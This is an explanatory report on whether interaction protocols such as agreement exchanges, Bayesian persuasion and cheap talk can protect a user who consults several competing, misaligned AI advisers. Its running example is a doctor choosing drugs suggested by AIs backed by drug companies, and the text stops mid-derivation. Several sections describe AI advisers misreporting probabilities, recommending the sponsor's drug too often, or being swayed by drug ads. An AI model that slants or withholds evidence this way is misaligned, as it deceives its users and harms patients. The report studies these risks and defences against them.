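# Whether interaction protocols can secure good outcomes from competing, misaligned AI systems

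## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An interaction protocol is a set of rules for a conversation that ends in a decision. The rules specify who sends which messages to whom, in what order, and what follows from them. Game theorists study such rules for cases where the decision-maker knows less than her advisers and the advisers have their own interests. Many people now take advice from AI systems, and the companies behind those systems also have their own interests. This report asks how far such rules can protect a user when none of the AI systems she can consult shares her goals.

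*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems about diagnosis and treatment, each backed by a different drug company. Every company wants patients to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. The doctor cares only about the patient, and she cannot change what the companies want. She can decide which systems to ask, in what order, what to pass on from one to another, and which services to keep. The question is whether such choices could make her prescriptions as good as they would be with an AI that wanted exactly what she wants.

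Parts of this near-future story are already in place. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that more than half of American physicians regularly use OpenEvidence, a free medical chatbot. The chatbot shows them advertisements, many from drug companies, on about 5% of their questions. OpenAI, UpToDate and Doximity offer rival tools. The Straits Times' *China’s graft crackdown sends drugmakers to doctors’ AI apps* (2026) reports that Alibaba Health is considering showing promoted research beside the AI's answers to physicians in China. An executive at another firm, Yidu Tech, described drugmakers who hope "to be ranked higher in searches", a service the firm did not yet offer.

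Some experimental evidence also suggests that it takes little to tilt a recommendation. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases, sometimes with a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (HealthDay, 2026) adds that the models did not become more likely to recommend treatments that lacked evidence. The advertisement changed which of several reasonable options the models preferred, and a doctor reading one answer would find that hard to notice. This is the kind of bias in the story, but it had a different cause. In the experiment, the advertisement was in the prompt,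 and no drug company had trained the models to favour anything.

### The terms, applied to one prescription

The *user* is the person who consults one or more AI systems before she must choose an action. Here she is the doctor choosing a prescription. A *provider* is the company or other party that deploys an AI system and has its own preferences over what the user does. Collina and colleagues mostly treat companies as the strategic parties, but they allow that an AI could itself be one if its designers tried and failed to give it the user's goals.

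The *state of the world* is the fact that determines which action is best, and nobody observes it directly. If the choice is between two drugs, A and B, the state is which one suits the patient. A *utility function* assigns each pair of action and state a number that measures how good the outcome is for a given party. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B |
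|---|---|---|---|
| She prescribes A, and A suits | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| She prescribes B, but A suits | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| She prescribes A, but B suits | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| She prescribes B, and B suits | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each maker's utility equals the doctor's, plus 0.2 if she prescribes its drug and minus 0.2 if she prescribes the rival's. Both makers are therefore *misaligned*, which means only that their utility functions differ from hers, not that they wish the patient harm. Whichever drug she prescribes, both makers do better if it suits the patient. But the maker of A wants her to prescribe A even when B suits the patient, which gives the maker a utility of 0.6 rather than 0.5. The two biases cancel, so the doctor's utility is the average of the makers', which will matter when she consults both.

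A *prior belief* is what a party thinks before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior belief* is what it thinks afterwards. Suppose each drug suits half of all patients, and the AIs can read a genetic panel that the doctor cannot. The panel points to the right drug 80% of the time. The doctor's prior that B suits a patient is 0.5. If she learned that the panel pointed to B, her posterior would be 0.8. Prescribing B would then give her an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, and prescribing A would give her 0.46. B is therefore the *best action given the evidence*, though it will be the wrong drug for one such patient in five. Without the panel, she can expect only 0.55 from either drug, so no protocol can add more than 0.09 in this example.

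On the same evidence, the maker of A expects 0.66 if she prescribes A and 0.44 if she prescribes B, so it has a reason to keep the panel from her.

Whether the company can do so depends partly on what the doctor knows about its AI. A *conversation rule* is a fixed policy for how a party continues any conversation, given what it knows. *Commitment* means fixing such a rule in advance, where the user can learn it. Collina and colleagues have in mind a company that trains a model, adds its safety layer and deploys the result. The doctor does not read the model's weights, but she knows which product she is using and how it has answered her and others before. If the company could quietly swap the model after she had formed her opinion of it, there would be no commitment, and its messages would be *cheap talk*, meaning messages that take nothing to send and come from a party that has not committed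 to a rule.

The doctor has a conversation rule as well. She might put the same question to every AI, or take the most promising answer and ask the others to criticise it. In Collina and colleagues' model, the companies commit first, all at the same time. The doctor then sees what they have deployed and chooses how to question the AIs and how to act on what she hears. A patient arrives only after that. The model extends Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, in which one informed sender commits to a rule for its messages and a receiver with the same prior then acts on what she learns. Collina and colleagues let both sides hold information and talk for many rounds.

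An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Suppose both makers deploy AIs that stay silent about the panel, and the doctor, without that information, always prescribes A. The maker of B's expected payoff is then 0.35. If it alone switched to an AI that revealed the panel, the doctor would follow the panel and the maker's expected payoff would rise to 0.64, so joint silence is not an equilibrium. Joint disclosure is an equilibrium because, when both AIs reveal the panel, neither maker can keep the doctor from learning it by switching to a silent AI. A game may have several equilibria, some much worse for the user than others, and she has no obvious way to steer the companies towards the one she prefers. Collina and colleagues therefore look for guarantees that hold in every equilibrium.

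### Agreement, pooled information and a good decision

When someone claims that a protocol "works", the claim may be any of three quite different ones.

*Agreement* means that the parties' stated beliefs are close to each other. For example, the doctor says that drug A has a 60% chance of suiting the patient, the AI says 62%, and they stop. *Information aggregation* is more demanding because it requires the parties to reach the belief they would hold if they had pooled everything they know. *High utility for the user* concerns the action rather than the belief, and means that the doctor prescribes well by her own standards at the end of the conversation.

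It would be convenient if agreement brought aggregation with it, and aggregation brought good decisions. Neither step is safe without further assumptions.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a four-state example that shows how two honest parties can agree and still miss what they jointly know. In a medical version of the example, a doctor knows whether a patient carries a certain gene variant, and an AI knows whether a scan shows a certain marking. All four combinations are equally likely. The drug works if the variant and the marking are both present or both absent, and fails otherwise. Knowing only their own observation, the doctor and the AI each put the chance that the drug works at one half. They share these estimates and find that they agree. Neither learns anything from the other's estimate, because it would have been one half whatever the other had observed.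 If they had shared their observations instead, they would have known for certain whether the drug works.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) show in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that agreement does not guarantee accuracy without an assumption about how the two parties' information is related. In their example, both parties assign a probability of one half from the start, even though their pooled information would settle the question. They assume, roughly, that one party's information is worth less once the other's is known. The example violates this assumption because each party's observation is worthless alone but decisive when combined with the other's.

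Some guarantees are weaker. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), for instance, gives conditions under which a human and a model quickly agree on predictions more accurate than the ones they began with. Those predictions can still be much less accurate than ones that used everything the two know between them. Agreement without such conditions is worth very little, because an AI could agree with the doctor at once by repeating her own estimate.

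Pooling information can also fail to produce a good prescription because the resulting belief may concern the wrong question. Suppose the doctor and the AI pool all they know about whether the patient has a bacterial infection and arrive at 95%, the best estimate their evidence permits. If the choice between A and B depends on the patient's kidneys, this estimate doesn't help her choose. Collina and colleagues therefore model an honest conversation as an exchange of the expected utility of every available action, as the user would value it, rather than the probability of a single proposition. The doctor must still act on what she learns. If she picks the better-looking drug only most of the time, no exchange of information can make up for the resulting loss.

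A doctor can also prescribe well without pooling of beliefs in the full sense. If a trustworthy AI tells her "prescribe B" and B is the best action given all the evidence, she gets the full benefit of the panel without learning that the probability was 0.8.

Collina and colleagues point out that agreement protocols are for cooperative parties, since they assume that each party states its true belief in every round. The maker of A expects 0.66 from one prescription and 0.44 from the other, so it has no reason to state its true belief unless the rules of the interaction give it one.

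### The yardstick

One possible standard for "high utility" is the *first-best utility*, which is what the doctor could expect if she saw everything the AIs see and acted on it. No protocol can exceed this, because no conversation can tell her more than the underlying data would. But it is a rather harsh standard for judging protocols, because conversations are short and messages can hold only limited information. Even an AI with no interests of its own might fail to convey everything.

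The fairer comparison is the *aligned-AI benchmark*, the utility the user would get from one AI that shared her utility function, under the same limits on communication. For example, a doctor may have three drugs to choose from, each equally likely to be the right one, and an AI that knows which it is but can send only a single "yes" or "no". The utilities are as before, 0.7 for the right drug and 0.4 for a wrong one, so the first-best utility is 0.7. One best strategy for an aligned AI is to send "yes" for the first drug and "no" for either of the others. The doctor would then prescribe correctly two times in three, for an expected utility of 0.6. If a protocol with misaligned AIs also gave her 0.6 under that limit, she would lose no utility to misalignment, and the 0.1 shortfall from first-best would be due to the limit on communication.

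The benchmark is relative, so meeting it does not guarantee a good outcome. If the genetic panel were no better than a coin toss, even an aligned AI with no other information could not raise the doctor above 0.55.

The benchmark also needs careful definition when the companies hold different data. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with many users, assumes that the imaginary aligned provider knows only what all the real providers know in common. This benchmark is lower than one set by an aligned AI with access to every company's records, so a guarantee measured against it is weaker.

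### What counts as protocol design

Asking what protocols can do alone sets aside some obvious remedies, such as retraining the AIs to share the user's goals. In their follow-up paper, Collina and colleagues give a reason to look beyond retraining: better training methods do not help the doctor if the company that would have to apply them prefers its model as it is.

Law and liability are the other large omission. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes a case from before the current generation of AI. Practice Fusion, which made software for patient records, admitted that it had solicited and received kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using the software to influence prescribing. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the company's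 marketing department helped design the alert. The remedy came from outside the interaction and did not require doctors to use the software differently. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve the criminal and civil investigations, and had to retain an independent body with the power to approve or reject any sponsored alert.

Protocol design changes the interaction and leaves the utility functions as they are. It sets the order in which the parties speak, such as whether an AI answers before or after seeing a rival's answer. It also sets who can see what. The doctor may question each AI in private or let them read one another's replies, and a company may deploy a separate conversation rule for each user or a single public one for all. The doctor may consult every AI for every patient, or evaluate them over a trial period and sign a contract with one. She may also commit to a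 rule, such as always reporting her honest estimates to the AIs.

A protocol can also include payments, as when the doctor's hospital pays a provider according to how accurate its forecasts are. These payments are hard to distinguish from liability, since a fine is also a payment that depends on conduct. The difference, as this report uses the terms, is that the parties accept a protocol's payments as part of the interaction, whereas a court can impose a fine without the company's agreement.

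## Pooling knowledge with an honest AI

Suppose for now that the AI has no stake in the prescription and always reports what it believes. The doctor still needs a protocol, because she and the AI each know things they can't easily share with the other. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* gives the example of a patient's reaction to touch, which a doctor notices but can hardly encode for a model. The model, in turn, has learned from far more patients than she will ever see. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds that law or contract may forbid the parties from sharing their data. In this section's protocols, the parties therefore exchange only estimates or recommendations.

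The foundation is Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. It concerns two perfect Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities exactly as the evidence requires. They start from the same prior and then observe different things. If their estimates are *common knowledge* (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

To see why, imagine a listener who hears the whole conversation and observes nothing else. If it is common knowledge that the AI's estimate is 0.7, then the AI would say 0.7 in every case the listener still considers possible, so the drug works in 70% of those cases. If it were also common knowledge that the doctor's estimate is 0.6, the drug would work in 60% of the same cases, which is a contradiction.

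The theorem implies that a conversation between such reasoners must end in agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that the reasoners can reach agreement by taking turns stating their current estimates.

### An exchange of three numbers

A small model from Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, makes a convenient example when put in medical terms. The AI has read two genetic markers and the doctor has carried out one examination. Each of the three results is positive or negative with equal chance, independently of the others. The probability that drug B suits the patient starts at 0.50, and the results change it as follows:

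- It rises by 0.20 if the first marker is positive and falls by 0.20 if it is negative.
- It rises by 0.15 if the examination has the same sign as the first marker and falls by 0.15 if it doesn't.
- It rises by 0.10 if the number of negative results among all three is even and falls by 0.10 if it is odd.

For this patient, both markers are positive and the examination is negative, so someone who knew all three results would put the probability at 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45.

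The AI speaks first and says 0.70, because without the examination result the last two adjustments are as likely to go up as down. The doctor knows it would have said 0.30 if the first marker had been negative, so she infers that the marker is positive. Her examination was negative, so she answers 0.55. She would have said 0.85 if it had been positive, so the AI can infer her result. The AI now knows everything relevant and says 0.45. The doctor infers that the second marker is positive, since a negative one would have led the AI to say 0.65, and she repeats 0.45. Both now hold the pooled belief without having described their observations, and the better prescription has changed from B to A.

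The exchange works only if the doctor and the AI share their numerical estimates. If they named only the drug they preferred, the AI would say "B". The doctor would also say "B" whatever her examination showed, because both of her possible estimates, 0.85 and 0.55, favour B. The AI would learn nothing from her answer, and they would stop there. Shi and colleagues calculate that with these weights an exchange of recommendations ends on the wrong action in a quarter of cases. The result also depends on when they stop. If they had agreed to stop once their estimates were within 0.2 of each other, they would have stopped at 0.70 and 0.55 and chosen B.

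### Why agreement comes quickly

In 2005, Scott Aaronson bounded the length of the conversation, which Aumann's theorem leaves open. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* restates his result: two Bayesians can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(ε²δ) bits. The bound is the same however many observations each of them has made. An exact probability may take many bits to write down, so in one of Aaronson's protocols each party says only "high", "low" or "medium", depending on whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to the imaginary listener's.

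The bound follows from tracking each estimate's squared error, (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if drug B suits the patient and 0 if it doesn't. When an honest Bayesian hears an estimate and answers with a different one, the answer draws on extra information, and the expected squared error falls by exactly the expected square of the move. In the example, the moves of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 lower the expected error by 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01.

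Now suppose that in every round the new estimate has at least a probability δ of differing from the last one by more than ε. Each round then removes at least ε²δ from the expected error. The error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* assumes that both parties are *calibrated*, meaning that events they give probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time. This replaces the assumptions that both are perfect Bayesians and that they share a correct prior, neither of which holds for a doctor working with a neural network. One can check calibration against a record of past cases without knowing how either party reasons.

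The protocol runs over many days, with a new patient each day. The model and the doctor each have their own data on the patient. The model outputs a prediction, the doctor answers with her own, and they alternate until two successive predictions lie within ε of each other. Both then observe the outcome. Either party may use all earlier conversations and outcomes.

Both parties must satisfy a condition called *conversation calibration*. For example, among all the days when the doctor had just said 0.55 and the model answered 0.45 in round 3, drug B must have suited the patient on 45%. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, with the roles reversed when the doctor speaks. Within each round, the condition depends only on the last two statements, which keeps the number of groups of days small enough to check and correct. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies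 the condition automatically.

If both parties are conversation-calibrated, over a long enough run they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This is Aaronson's bound, but it requires a much weaker assumption. On those days, their final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's first prediction, and the improvement grows with the length of the conversation.

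The paper also gives an efficient procedure that turns any existing model into a suitable partner. The procedure uses the model's own prediction in the first round, then adjusts later predictions to keep them approximately calibrated, whoever the model is working with. There is no such procedure for the doctor, so her calibration remains an assumption, and I would not expect it to hold for a doctor who tends to accept whatever the model predicts.

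In another version, the doctor doesn't have to state numbers either. Each party names the action it currently thinks best, and they stop when each estimates that the other's suggestion is within ε of the best. This lowers the bound to 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 instead of 1,000 in the case above. But the parties can agree quickly on a wrong action, as in the three-marker example, where those who named only drugs agreed at once on the wrong one.

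### When agreement also pools information

The AI and the doctor can also agree without learning anything from each other, as with the gene variant and the scan in the previous section. In the simplest case, each holds one random bit, and the question is whether the bits differ. Both say 1/2 and stop, although they could have known the answer for certain by sharing their bits. Checking their record would never reveal this, because the bits differ half the time and their estimates therefore pass every calibration test.

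Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner's remedy, in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, is a condition on how the two parties' information fits together. Write E(D) for the expected squared error of the best estimate given the doctor's observation, E(M) for the error given the model's, E(D, M) for the error given both, and E(∅) for the error given neither. The condition, which they call *rectangle substitutes*, is

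E(D) − E(D, M) ≤ E(∅) − E(M).

The left side is the value of the model's observation to someone who already has the doctor's, and the right side is its value to someone who has neither. The inequality must hold at the start, and it must still hold however we narrow down the doctor's possible observations and, separately, the model's, because a conversation narrows them in this way.

With the two random bits, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails badly. It holds for the earlier genetic panel, which is right 80% of the time, if the doctor's examination is equally reliable and errs independently. The error is 0.25 with neither result, 0.16 with one and about 0.118 with both, so the panel reduces the error by 0.09 on its own but by only about 0.042 once the examination is known.

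Under rectangle substitutes, parties who nearly agree are also close to the pooled belief, however little they have told each other. The proof sorts possible estimates into bands. If the parties nearly agree, their estimates usually fall into the same band, so the doctor would learn little from hearing which band the AI's estimate is in. The substitutes condition implies that she would be close to the pooled belief after hearing this, so she must have been close to it already.

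The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three-marker example violates it, because the doctor's examination is worth nothing on its own and 0.0325 to someone who knows both markers, yet the exchange still pooled all the information. It is hard to say how often the condition holds in medicine. It is plausible when the doctor and the AI have two noisy readings of the same fact, but much less so in cases like drug interactions, where the AI's knowledge that one drug clashes with another is of little use until someone finds out that the patient takes the other drug.

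In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues drop the common prior and replace the substitutes condition with a weaker one. They consider three classes of prediction rules: rules that use only the AI's data, rules that use only the doctor's, and a benchmark class that may use both. The *weak learning* condition says that whenever some rule in the benchmark class beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's data also does, if only slightly. The condition fails if each party holds one random bit, the task is to predict whether the bits differ, and the benchmark includes the rule that compares them, because neither bit alone allows a better prediction than a constant guess.

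The parties again alternate predictions for each case, this time for a fixed number of rounds, and then see the outcome. Besides staying calibrated, each party must predict at least as well as the best single rule in its own class, measured by squared error, on each set of cases where it heard the same prediction and gave the same reply. If both parties do this and the weak learning condition holds, after enough rounds their final predictions are about as accurate as the best rule in the benchmark class, even though neither party sees the other's data.

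For perfect Bayesians with any prior, this guarantees that the estimates they agree on are at least as accurate as the best linear function of everything they collectively know. This is consistent with the two-bit example, because the best linear function of two random bits for predicting whether they differ is the constant 1/2. The guarantee holds there but is useless, so a user of this result has to check whether the benchmark class contains a rule accurate enough to be worth matching.

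### How little agreement can be worth

Agreement is safe for the doctor under these conditions. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measure how much she can lose when it isn't. The parties they study are honest and want the same thing, and each repeatedly names the action it thinks best.

In a two-party case of their construction, each party receives a random digit from 0 to 9, and the right action is to name the last digit of the sum. A right answer of "0" is worth 1, any other right answer is worth slightly less, and a wrong answer is worth 0. Whatever digit a party holds, all ten answers are equally likely to be right, so "0" looks slightly better than the rest. Both parties therefore say "0" for as long as the conversation lasts. They are right one time in ten, for an expected utility of 0.1.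 If one of them read out its digit, the other could answer correctly every time.

Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that the outcome can't be worse than this if the agreement is *lasting*, meaning that no further rounds could change the recommendation because each party would now recommend the same action whatever it had observed. Suppose all combinations of observations are divided into blocks, each pairing a set of possible observations for one party with a set for the other. Let N be the smallest number of blocks such that someone told only which block the observations fall in could still obtain utility α. Two parties in lasting agreement then get at least α/√N, if no outcome has negative utility. In the digit example, 100 blocks are enough to reveal both digits, so the lower bound is about 0.1, which is what the parties get.

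If a conversation of ten well-chosen bits would be enough to obtain utility α, lasting agreement guarantees only α/32. This guarantee also shrinks as more parties join. With N = 100, it is 0.1α for two parties and about 0.016α for ten.

Lasting agreement can take a long time to reach. In another of their examples, each party receives a number between 1 and *k*, and the parties must say whether their numbers are equal or one apart. Unless a party's number is at the edge of the range, it thinks "different" is more likely. Both therefore usually say "different" in the first round and appear to agree. But those answers reveal that neither number is at the edge, so the range shrinks by one at each end, and a party whose number is at the new edge changes its mind. The expected number of rounds grows in proportion to *k*. If each party had said whether its number was odd or even, both would have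 known the answer after exchanging two bits.

So stating one's current opinion isn't always a good way for honest parties to talk. Bedaywi and colleagues offer an alternative in which each party reports only which of a limited number of groups its observation belongs to. If some short conversation achieves a given utility, their algorithm efficiently finds one that achieves nearly as much. The number of bits the parties exchange doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, though it can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest conversation that achieves the given utility. They also show that if decisions must be perfect, no efficient algorithm can avoid exponential growth in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

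They also show that weak learning implies a short conversation would be enough. The favourable results about agreement therefore apply to problems where a purpose-built exchange would also have worked. The doctor may still prefer agreement in practice, because the algorithm needs a full description of how observations, actions and rewards are related, while *Collaborative Prediction* needs only a record of past cases.

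### What the constants say

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues build on these results and give explicit constants. The parties exchange the expected utility of every action, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 3|A|/(ζ²δ) rounds, where |A| is the number of actions, the two lists are within ζ of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If the information substitutes condition holds, the doctor's estimate for each action is then within 10ζ^(1/3) of the value she would calculate from the pooled evidence.

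With two drugs and δ = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

| Tolerance ζ | Rounds | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,000 | 4.64 |
| 0.001 | 60 million | 1 |
| 0.000125 | 3.84 billion | 0.5 |

No estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 can be wrong by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative until the parties have talked for more than 60 million rounds. Halving the bound multiplies the number of rounds by 64. In the previous section's example, the genetic panel was worth 0.09 to the doctor, and lowering the bound to 0.09 would take about 113 trillion rounds.

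These are worst-case bounds. They cover every arrangement of information that meets the condition, but an actual conversation may take only three messages, as the exchange about the markers did. The bounds show that the error goes to zero as the parties talk for longer. They give the doctor no assurance about a conversation of realistic length, so she would have to get that from tests.

Another reason for caution about single patients is that Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner define both agreement and accuracy as averages over all cases, which allows a large error on a rare patient. Collina and colleagues instead state their error bound for the case at hand.

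### Tests on language models

Language models might fail earlier, by never reaching agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two fairly small open models. Each copy started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposed a number with a justification, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all the honest copies held the same number and one of them had started with it.

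Only 41.6% of 600 runs without hostile participants succeeded, even though no copy had any reason to prefer one number over another. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. It was also lower when the prompt mentioned that hostile participants might exist, even though none were present. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs without this warning and 59.1% with it.

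Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile copies to eight honest copies of the larger model, running each setup 25 times. Even one hostile copy sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid number. The experiment tests whether models can complete a protocol, but not whether they can pool evidence, because they had no evidence to pool. The hostile copies also followed a single strategy and had to send everyone the same message. Stronger models may well do better.

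The maze experiments of Shi and colleagues come closer to the doctor's problem, since each participant has information that the other lacks. Two copies of a model each saw a different half of the cells in a six-by-six maze. They chose each move by exchanging messages for up to four rounds. Each message was a recommended move in some runs and a probability for every possible move in others. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, ten times each.

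Asking the models to state probabilities worked no better than exchanging recommendations for three of the four models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then put conversation calibration into practice by training a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability based on the previous message. After four rounds, every model's average success rate was at least double what it had been with uncorrected probabilities.

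Part of this gain comes from the layout of the mazes, which ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any prediction favouring up or left with even odds on down and right did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the crude rule after several rounds, which is modest evidence that the model was using finer information in the probabilities.

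Longer messages didn't help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses, including reasoning, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze. For these models at least, a short calibrated message was more useful than a long explanation.

### The step that fails when a party misreports

The correction in the maze experiments dealt with honest errors, such as overconfidence or drifting towards what the other party had just said. Shi and colleagues prove that, in their model of chained evidence, the correction can undo any fixed distortion of this kind as long as different beliefs lead to different reports. An AI that always exaggerates by the same amount is still informative, because the doctor can learn from past cases what its numbers mean.

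Deliberate misreporting can remove that information, and the proof of agreement then breaks at the claim that every move lowers the expected error. Let *q* be the last statement, *p* the new one and *y* the outcome. By ordinary algebra, the fall in expected squared error is

E[(q − y)²] − E[(p − y)²] = E[(q − p)²] + 2E[(q − p)(p − y)].

If the new speaker is conversation-calibrated, the outcome averages *p* among all cases with the same *q* and *p*, so the last term is zero. Only the square of the move remains, and the limit on the number of rounds follows from it. If the speaker misreports, the last term can be negative and outweigh the gain.

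Suppose the AI sees the genetic panel, which is right 80% of the time, but reports a 0.2 chance that drug B suits the patient whatever the panel shows. The doctor starts at 0.5. If she believes the AI, she moves to 0.2, they agree at once, and she prescribes drug A to everyone. The square of the move is 0.09, but the last term is −0.18, so the expected error rises from 0.25 to 0.34. If she knows how the AI behaves, she learns nothing from its answer and stays at 0.5, so the gap of 0.3 between them never closes. Either way, her expected utility is 0.55 instead of the 0.64 that the panel would have given her. No correction based on past cases can recover the difference, because the AI's answer doesn't depend on the panel's result.

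## Taking advice from one AI that has its own goals

An AI that ignores the evidence does little for its maker once the doctor knows how it behaves, so a company that wants to sell more of drug A does better with an AI whose advice is at least sometimes worth following. Suppose at first that the doctor knows what the company wants and reasons perfectly. How much she can learn still depends on whether the company can commit to a conversation rule.

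### A company that can commit

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, explain the case with commitment using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which tests to order, which witnesses to call) and must then report its full result truthfully, but he can choose an investigation that leaves the judge unsure.

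The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. With no evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If the investigation revealed the truth in every case, she would convict 30% of defendants and always be right.

The prosecutor's best investigation has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". Every guilty defendant gets the result "guilty", and so does a fraction *x* of the innocent ones. After that result, the probability of guilt is

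0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*),

which is at least 0.5 as long as *x* is no more than 3/7. At *x* = 3/7, the result "guilty" comes up in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. The judge is then exactly indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. A slightly smaller *x* would give her a strict reason to.

No other investigation gets more convictions. Evidence that sometimes raises a rational person's estimate must at other times lower it, so the judge's probabilities of guilt must average 0.3 over all cases. If she convicts in a share *c* of cases, and her probability of guilt is at least 0.5 in each, then 0.5*c* can't exceed 0.3, so *c* can't exceed 60%.

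Half of the people she convicts are innocent. She is right about the 30% who are guilty and the 40% she acquits, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as with no evidence. Knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions doesn't help her, because once she sees the result "guilty", acquitting is no better than convicting.

The same thing can happen to the doctor. Suppose drug A suits 30% of patients and drug B suits the rest, and the AI deployed by the maker of A can tell which drug suits each patient. The utilities from the earlier example give the following outcomes.

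| What the AI recommends | Patients given A | Doctor's utility | Maker of A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she always prescribes B | 0% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| A for everyone it suits and for 3/7 of the others | 60% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| The right drug for every patient | 30% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Unlike the prosecutor, the maker of A cares whether its recommendations are right, and it would gain 0.21 by moving from silence to full honesty. But it gains another 0.03 by recommending A too often, and the doctor then loses all of the 0.09 she could have gained from the AI's knowledge. So she may gain nothing even when their interests mostly align. Kamenica and Gentzkow even find that aligning two parties' preferences more closely can reduce how much they communicate.

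What the doctor does have is a floor. She can always ignore the AI, so a perfectly rational user never does worse than 0.61.

She could do better by committing to a rule before the company commits to its own. If she announced that she would prescribe A only when it was at least 90% likely to suit the patient, the AI could wrongly recommend A for at most one patient in 30, and her utility would rise to 0.69. The rule would be hard to keep, however. If the company deployed an AI whose recommendations of A were right 60% of the time, each refusal to prescribe A would lower her expected utility by 0.06, and the company might expect her to give in.

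The company's commitment may also be imperfect. *Bayesian Persuasion* leaves this out, but *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank whose report follows an announced rule with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the country's leader wants. Readers can't tell which kind they have. In the doctor's case, the company might sometimes override its deployed AI and recommend A regardless of the patient. If it does so more than 3/7 of the time, the doctor should ignore every recommendation of A, even if the AI is always honest when not overridden.

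### A company that cannot commit

Without any commitment, the maker of A can't influence the doctor through its AI. The maker wants her to prescribe A whichever drug suits the patient, so if any message made her more likely to prescribe it, the AI would send that message every time. She knows this and prescribes B to everyone, which gives her a payoff of 0.61 and the maker 0.41.

Cheap talk can do better when the adviser doesn't want the same action in every case. Suppose the doctor is choosing a dose instead of a drug. The right dose for a patient is *m*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the AI knows *m*. If the doctor gives a dose *y*, she loses (*y* − *m*)² and the maker loses (*y* − *m* − *b*)². The maker would therefore like every patient to take *b* more than the right dose, but even the maker doesn't want a large dose for a patient who needs very little.

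The AI can't credibly state exact doses. If the doctor believed them, the AI would add *b* to each. If she subtracted *b* to correct for this, it would add more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect divides the possible values into ranges and reveals only which range contains the true value. Ranges can be credible where exact doses aren't, because the AI can exaggerate only by naming the next range up, and for most patients this would raise the dose beyond what even the maker wants. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the original proof without changing the theorem.

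This requirement determines the cut-offs. When the doctor hears a range, her best dose is its midpoint. For a patient exactly at a cut-off, the AI must be indifferent between the ranges on either side, or it would misreport patients close to that cut-off. It is indifferent when its preferred dose, the cut-off plus *b*, is halfway between the two midpoints. If the cut-offs in order are *a*₀ = 0, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to 1, this means

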